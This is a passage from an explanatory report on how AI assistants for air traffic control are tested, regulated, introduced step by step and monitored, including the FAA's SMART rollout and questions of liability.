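Simulators are very good for finding design faults, because one clear example is enough to reveal a fault. Designers don't need a confidence interval to act on the report that Hawk let aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level. Simulators are also better for comparing two designs than for estimating how safe either one is. If controllers notice a failed function in 10 seconds with one display and in 40 with another, they will probably still notice it sooner with the first display in a real control room, even if both times change. This reasoning fails when the simulator favours one design, for instance because data-link messages always arrive without delay.

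Researchers can also provoke failures that might occur once a year in live traffic. Suppose they plant 40 faulty instructions in a trial and controllers miss 6 of them. The estimated miss rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 percent if the cases are independent. That interval is wide, but waiting for the same faults to occur naturally could take years and might produce none.

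That result is one part of a risk model, in which each part can rest on the most suitable evidence.

| What the model needs | Possible source |
|---|---|
| How often the assistant makes a dangerous error | Fast simulation with varied weather, climb rates and pilot responses |
| How often controllers miss the error | Planted faults in real-time trials |
| How often controllers resolve a loss of separation | Staged incidents in real-time trials, and incident reports |
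| How often TCAS and the pilots prevent a collision | Incident reports and studies of the equipment |
| How often several protections fail together | Accident reports, hazard analysis and expert judgement |

*Safety performance functions to predict separation minima infringements in en-route airspace* describes a model of this kind. The model combines incident data with expert knowledge to predict how often each protection will succeed. It does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. For an assistant, live data can later correct the estimates from simulation. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes Bluebird's plan for a "shadow" trial, in which its agents would work on live traffic data for a real sector without controlling the aircraft.

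The last row of the table will probably remain the least certain, because such combinations are rare and differ between control centres. The team should therefore calculate the collision rate with the lowest and highest plausible values for that row. If only one result meets the target, more hours of ordinary simulation will not settle whether the assistant is safe enough. The team would do better to remove a shared cause of failure, for example by giving the assistant and the conflict alert separate power supplies and separate sources of radar data.

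## Getting approval and introducing the assistant step by step

A European air navigation service provider that wants to use an assistant must show in writing that the change is safe, and its national aviation authority may review the evidence before the assistant goes into service. Neighbouring control centres need to know how the change will affect their work. Controllers have no formal veto, but the assistant will be of little value if they refuse to use it.

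### What European law asks for

EU Regulation 2017/373 covers changes to the "functional system", the people, procedures and equipment that together provide a service. The provider therefore assesses a new assistant as one change, together with the training, staffing and any higher traffic limit that come with it. The provider notifies the authority, defines the scope of the change, identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and reduces them where necessary. It must also specify how it will check that the service stays safe afterwards.

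Meeting the criteria should make the service at least as safe as before. The regulation allows two exceptions: a temporary loss of safety that later improvements will offset, and a permanent loss that has other benefits. Neither may create an unacceptable risk. A provider that wants an assistant mainly to increase capacity could try to use the second exception, but it would have to admit the loss and justify it. A trial as small as CODA's cannot rule out a loss of safety, so it supports neither kind of case.

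The authority chooses which changes to review by weighing how serious the consequences could be and how likely the provider's argument is to be complex or unfamiliar. It would almost certainly review an AI assistant that sends instructions to aircraft. Since 2023, EU rules have also required EASA to certify equipment that supports controller-pilot communication or the separation of aircraft, so the manufacturer needs approval as well as the provider.

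### EASA's levels of AI

EASA published its current guidance on machine learning as a concept paper in 2024. The paper covers the first two of the agency's three levels, each with two parts. EASA asks for more as the software gains authority.

| Level | Division of work | Explanation | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Software gathers or analyses information | Little beyond good display design | Full |
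| 1B, cognitive assistance | Software recommends, and the person decides and acts | Reasons the person can use in the time available | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Software carries out tasks under a division of work fixed in advance | Feedback on what it is doing as well as reasons | Full, with the power to override |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and software can change the division as they work | A shared view of the situation and of each other's intentions | Partial |

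At level 3A, the software runs the operation but a person can still intervene, which is no longer possible at 3B. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, because civil cockpits today have nothing like 2B software, which can take the initiative and negotiate with the people it works with.

CODA has modes on both sides of that threshold. In Proactive-Light, it takes on a task only after the controller approves, which is close to 2A. In Proactive-Strong, it changes the division of work by itself, as a 2B system would, although it can't negotiate. A provider could therefore seek approval for Proactive-Light first and wait for evidence from live use before seeking approval for Proactive-Strong.

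In November 2025 EASA issued its first formal rule proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal turns much of the guidance into general specifications for levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular fields, including air traffic management. Until such rules take effect, a provider has to satisfy the 2017 regulation and can use the guidance to decide what evidence to collect.

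The EU's AI Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic and supplying water or electricity, but not for managing air traffic. Instead, the Act amends the EU's main aviation law. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The EASA proposal is meant to do this.

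The Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan writes that it currently rules them out. However, a model that sometimes invents facts would have great difficulty meeting requirements for accuracy and robustness.

### The United States and Britain

The FAA runs and regulates American air traffic control. Its *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) applies to the Air Traffic Organization, the branch that provides the service. Staff describe a proposed change, identify its hazards, analyse and assess the risks, and decide how to treat them. This procedure is similar to the European one. A separate FAA office oversees the branch, but both answer to the same administrator, so outsiders depend more on what the agency publishes than they do in Europe.

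*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the FAA's existing powers are generally enough to govern AI in aviation. Deciding what the agency should accept as proof of safety is harder. According to an FAA research plan, AI algorithms are difficult to certify because they may change over time and may not always respond the same way. The agency planned to develop a certification framework with NASA.

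Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 in its law after leaving the EU, so NATS has to make much the same case to the Civil Aviation Authority. The authority's approach to AI also draws on the British government's general principles, which include safety, transparency and accountability.

### A safety argument for one handover

Engineers call the provider's written justification a safety argument or safety case. It starts with a claim, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The handover examined earlier, in which the assistant tells a pilot by data link to contact the next sector, is small enough to serve as an example.

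The claim could be that, in this sector and at its present traffic limit, handovers with version 1 of the assistant are at least as safe as handovers by controllers alone. Each condition has to hold in practice. Because the claim covers only version 1, an update needs a new assessment. If the claim is also limited to aircraft with data link, the software must reject all others.

To judge whether the assistant is "at least as safe", the provider needs to know how often handovers go wrong now. Suppose it examines 40,000 past handovers and finds 60 in which the aircraft crossed the border without contacting the next sector. The provider could then set that rate, 15 in 10,000, as the upper limit for the assistant. The regulation accepts such indirect measures if they relate to safety risk. The provider would also need a limit on early handovers, because an assistant could eliminate late ones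 by handing over every aircraft too soon.

| Smaller claim | Analysis | Simulation | Live use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a message only when the flight is ready | Hazard analysis and checks of the software's rules | Thousands of fast runs with varied traffic | Comparison with controllers' own handovers | Plans the controller has not entered |
| Controllers stop a wrong message in time | Estimate of the time available | Planted errors in real-time trials | Expert review of messages that went out | Habits after months of use |
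| Controllers can take over every open handover if the assistant fails | List of shared power and data sources | Sudden shutdown in heavy traffic | Planned shutdowns in quiet traffic | Several failures at once |
| Somebody finds an aircraft that never calls the next sector | Check that each open task has one owner | Pseudo-pilots who fail to call | Records of late calls | Neighbouring centres with different systems |

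The first two claims are not independent. If the controller has a plan that the software can't detect, only the controller can stop a premature message, so the software doesn't count as a second protection. The argument then depends on the display proposed earlier, which shows upcoming handovers and lets the controller quickly hold one.

The last column belongs in the argument because an authority can decide whether a gap is acceptable for three months in one sector only if the provider has disclosed it. The authority can also set a condition of approval to address a gap, for example that the provider may not raise the traffic limit until it has a year of data on controllers' habits.

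### From shadow running to routine use

A provider can close some gaps only by using the assistant with real traffic. It can do this in steps, each with a little more at stake than the last.

| Step | What the assistant does | What the provider learns for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Receives live data, but its decisions go only into a log | How it handles real traffic, faulty data and unusual requests |
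| Visible suggestions | Proposes each handover, and the controller sends it | Whether controllers agree with it, and whether it distracts them on a normal shift |
| Limited live use | Sends messages in one sector at set hours, with an extra controller present | How pilots and neighbouring sectors respond |
| Wider use | Works in more sectors, at night, in storms and at peak times | Whether the results hold for other teams and conditions |
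| Routine use | Works with normal staffing | How habits and skills change, and which rare problems occur |

Shadow running produces far more data than a simulator trial. Suppose a trial has eleven runs with 40 handovers each, or 440 in total. A sector with 400 flights a day produces 12,000 handovers in a month. If the assistant misjudges 2 in 1,000, the trial will contain about one misjudged handover and the month of shadow running about 24.

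The team still needs a way to recognise the errors, because no message goes out and nothing visibly goes wrong. For handovers, the team can simply check whether the controller gave the flight another instruction after the assistant would have handed it over. If so, the handover would probably have been premature. An expert can then review those cases and exclude the trivial ones. The check also reveals plans that controllers never entered in the system, which were the weakest point in the argument.

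The same check wouldn't work for software that resolves conflicts. If the controller turned one aircraft and the assistant would have turned the other, the live recording can't show what the assistant's turn would have led to, so the team has to continue each such case in a simulator. Bluebird's planned shadow trial will have the same problem, because its agents make all the decisions for a sector.

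Shadow running also can't show how much controllers would rely on the assistant, because they can't see it. Showing them its suggestions provides some evidence, but controllers still send each message themselves and are likely to check it first. The provider can observe how controllers supervise the assistant only once the assistant sends messages itself.

The provider will probably choose quiet hours for the first live use, which limits the harm an error can do. But good results in a quiet sector are weak evidence of how the assistant will perform on a busy afternoon. The provider should keep the traffic limit unchanged while it introduces the assistant. If it also raised the limit and controllers then reported more late handovers, it couldn't tell whether the assistant or the extra traffic had caused them.

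Controllers need training before and during these steps. European licensing rules require conversion training when the provider's safety assessment finds that a change makes it necessary, and controllers must complete it before working in the new conditions. The rules also require refresher training at least every three years, including practice with abnormal situations. Because the software may change several times a year, the provider should schedule practice with a failed assistant, and with no assistant, more often than the rules require.

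### Stopping rules and incident reports

Before each step, the provider should write down what would make it stop the trial. Otherwise, after something has gone wrong, the people who have worked on the assistant for years will decide whether it was serious enough to stop. Some events should stop the trial at once, such as a loss of separation to which the assistant contributed or a message sent to the wrong aircraft.

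Less serious errors need a numerical limit. Suppose the provider expects 2 premature handovers in 1,000 and decides to stop the trial if it counts 6 or more in any block of 1,000. If the true rate is 2, the chance of stopping unnecessarily is 1.7 percent for each block. If the true rate is 6, the chance of stopping is 55 percent after the first block and 91 percent by the end of the third. A limit of 5 would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. These calculations assume that the errors are independent.

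Someone on duty must also be able to switch the assistant off without asking the project team. If controllers have to justify every shutdown to a manager, they may wait too long. Restarting it should be harder than stopping it and should require a decision by someone outside the project.

Logs can't capture everything, so the provider also depends on reports. EU law requires controllers to report specified safety occurrences within 72 hours, and generally protects them from punishment for mistakes they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The provider should also invite reports of events involving the assistant that had no consequences, such as a message that the controller cancelled just in time. The form needs fields for what the assistant displayed and when, because the safety team can't tell from "late handover" alone whether the software played a part.

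### What acceptance and override rates can reveal

Once the assistant is in use, the provider can track how often controllers accept, cancel or reverse its actions. A sudden rise in cancellations is a warning, and may follow a software update, a new route structure or a faulty data source. A gradual fall in cancellations is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the assistant has improved or that controllers have stopped checking.

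Suppose controllers rightly hold back 150 of 10,000 handovers in the first month and 50 in the sixth. To explain the fall, experts review a random sample of 1,000 handovers that went ahead in each of the two months. In the first month's sample they find one that a controller should have stopped, which suggests about 10 in the whole month. The assistant therefore made about 160 errors that month, and controllers caught 94 percent of them.

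If the experts again find one error in the sixth month, the assistant now makes about 60 errors and has clearly improved. If they find ten, it still makes about 150, and controllers catch only a third of them. The number of cancellations is the same in both cases, so without the expert review the provider could easily report growing complacency as growing acceptance. The review takes some expert time each month.

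The provider should examine the rates by sector, time of day and type of traffic. Comparing individual controllers is riskier, because a controller who expects a manager to ask about many cancellations may start letting doubtful messages through.

### The FAA's SMART system

In September 2026, the United States began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in air traffic management. It helps people plan the flow of traffic and does not control individual aircraft, so its purpose is quite different from that of CODA or DIRC.

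The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page fact sheet, describes a "planning layer" that predicts demand, capacity and the effects of weather, mainly before flights depart. The "potential conflicts" it looks for are clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due in one area at once, rather than predicted losses of separation. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

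Advice from SMART passes through several people. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) explains that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. In this account, local managers then decide whether to act, whereas some news reports say that controllers accept or reject the advice. On EASA's scale, SMART would fit level 1B.

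The tool can still affect safety. If it underestimates traffic and managers follow its advice, more aircraft may enter a sector than the controllers on duty can handle. The controllers would have to notice this early enough to restrict the flow. A safety argument for SMART would therefore need evidence on forecast errors and on how quickly managers correct them.

#### From Washington to the whole country in seven weeks

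In June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a software company, for a 12-year contract worth $875 million. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers SMART and a new system for traffic management data to replace one that is decades old.

Officials had told the public to expect a slow introduction. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would take time to "develop it, deploy it, debug it, train on it" and spoke of having the software ready in two and a half years (Flying, *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, 2026). In September, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). That month, TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week* reported that the company was aiming for one to two years.

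Limited use began on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington. Daleo had reported in *Flying* that the first demonstration would focus on en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The FAA then added the en-route centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion Across Entire US Airspace* (2026). On 10 November the FAA announced the extension to all 22 en-route centres.

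That was 50 days after the start. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) mentions a planned 90-day evaluation. If it began with the first flights, it would have lasted until 20 December, 40 days after the FAA extended the tool to the whole country.

The agency credited SMART with helping to find better routes for 180 flights, or between three and four a day. Each saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. The figures do not include how many recommendations managers rejected, how many of the flights they would have rerouted anyway, or whether other flights lost time as a result. Similar flights on comparable days without SMART would have provided a baseline. The savings also measure efficiency and do not show how often a forecast was wrong.

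#### Objections from Congress, the union's view and the ground stop

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA asking it to suspend the Washington rollout (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no staff training. Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers heard about the tool only days in advance or not at all. They also questioned the choice of Washington, where 67 people had died in a mid-air collision in January 2025.

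*Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the members wanted an answer by 19 October. Ryan and Pope note that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. The FAA may have run tests that it did not publish, but outsiders have no way to judge them. The most useful thing the agency could publish is the conditions that SMART had to meet before it went nationwide.

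The controllers' union, NATCA, had been more favourable. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in April that the union was a "partner" on SMART, and that the tool was for planning and "not about somehow separating airplanes". He thought it could give controllers more time for emergencies and bad weather, but added that "we should remain skeptics until it's actually in our hands". He said this five months before the tool went into use, so his comments don't show how well it works. The complaint in the letter could also still be right, because an agency can consult a union's leaders and still tell the staff too late.

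Other critics were less concerned about safety than about priorities. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports their view that the programme will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

On 13 November, three days after the nationwide extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country because of a telecommunications outage. Blake (2026), in *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop*, reports that Duffy and Air Space Intelligence denied any connection with SMART and blamed overloaded switches in a network run by another contractor. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the department was still investigating whether the AI had contributed. The timing alone is weak evidence that it did, but a slower introduction would have made the question easier to settle, because investigators could have compared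 centres that had SMART with centres that didn't.

Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, considers the debate overdue. The FAA has already approved ACAS X, a successor to TCAS whose decision logic came from computer optimisation. As with TCAS, its orders override the controller's. The approval is a good precedent for accepting logic that no human wrote by hand. But engineers fixed that logic in advance and tested it on huge numbers of simulated encounters before anyone relied on it, so the approval gives little support for skipping published tests.

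### What the international controllers' federation wants

IFATCA, the federation that took part in CODA, supports automation that helps controllers. Under its long-standing policy, the controller must remain the key element of the system and be able to step in in situations the designers did not foresee. It also opposes adding to controllers' workload until there is proof that people and automation together can cope with it in both normal and abnormal situations.

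These conditions are close to what a careful safety argument would require anyway. They also protect jobs and working conditions. That is a federation's proper role, but it gives an authority reason to ask both sides for evidence. The workload demand is the most awkward for a provider, because it rules out using an assistant to justify more traffic from the first day.

IFATCA's policy on liability goes further, holding that controllers should not be liable for an incident caused by inaccurate data that they could not check. This would apply very often with machine learning, because a controller who has five seconds to answer an advisory can look at the traffic but can't check the calculation behind the advice.

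### Who answers for an accident

No international treaty settles who pays when air traffic control contributes to an accident, so it depends on national law. In the United States, victims normally sue the federal government rather than the individual controller. In Europe, the provider or the state usually pays compensation, but prosecutors in many countries can also charge individuals.

The collision over Überlingen led to both kinds of case. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline, because the state had let a Swiss company control part of its airspace without a valid legal basis. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. The convictions concerned how the company had organised the night shift and the technical work. Managers who introduce an assistant can therefore be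 responsible for the conditions in which a controller makes a mistake.

The manufacturer may be liable too. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

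None of this removes the dilemma Kirwan described, in which controllers have to justify both following bad advice and rejecting good advice. A court would probably ask what a competent controller could reasonably have done with the same information in the same time. A controller who accepted advice to climb one aircraft into another that was plainly visible on the display would be in a weak position, much weaker than that of a controller who had eight seconds to decide and no sign of the other aircraft.

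The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A provider puts controllers in this position if it tells them to check every action of the assistant but gives them too much traffic to do so. It can avoid this by specifying which checks it expects for each task, confirming in trials that controllers have time to make them, and accepting responsibility for everything else. The assistant's log should record exactly what was on the controller's screen and for how long, so that the controller does not have to prove it from memory after an accident.
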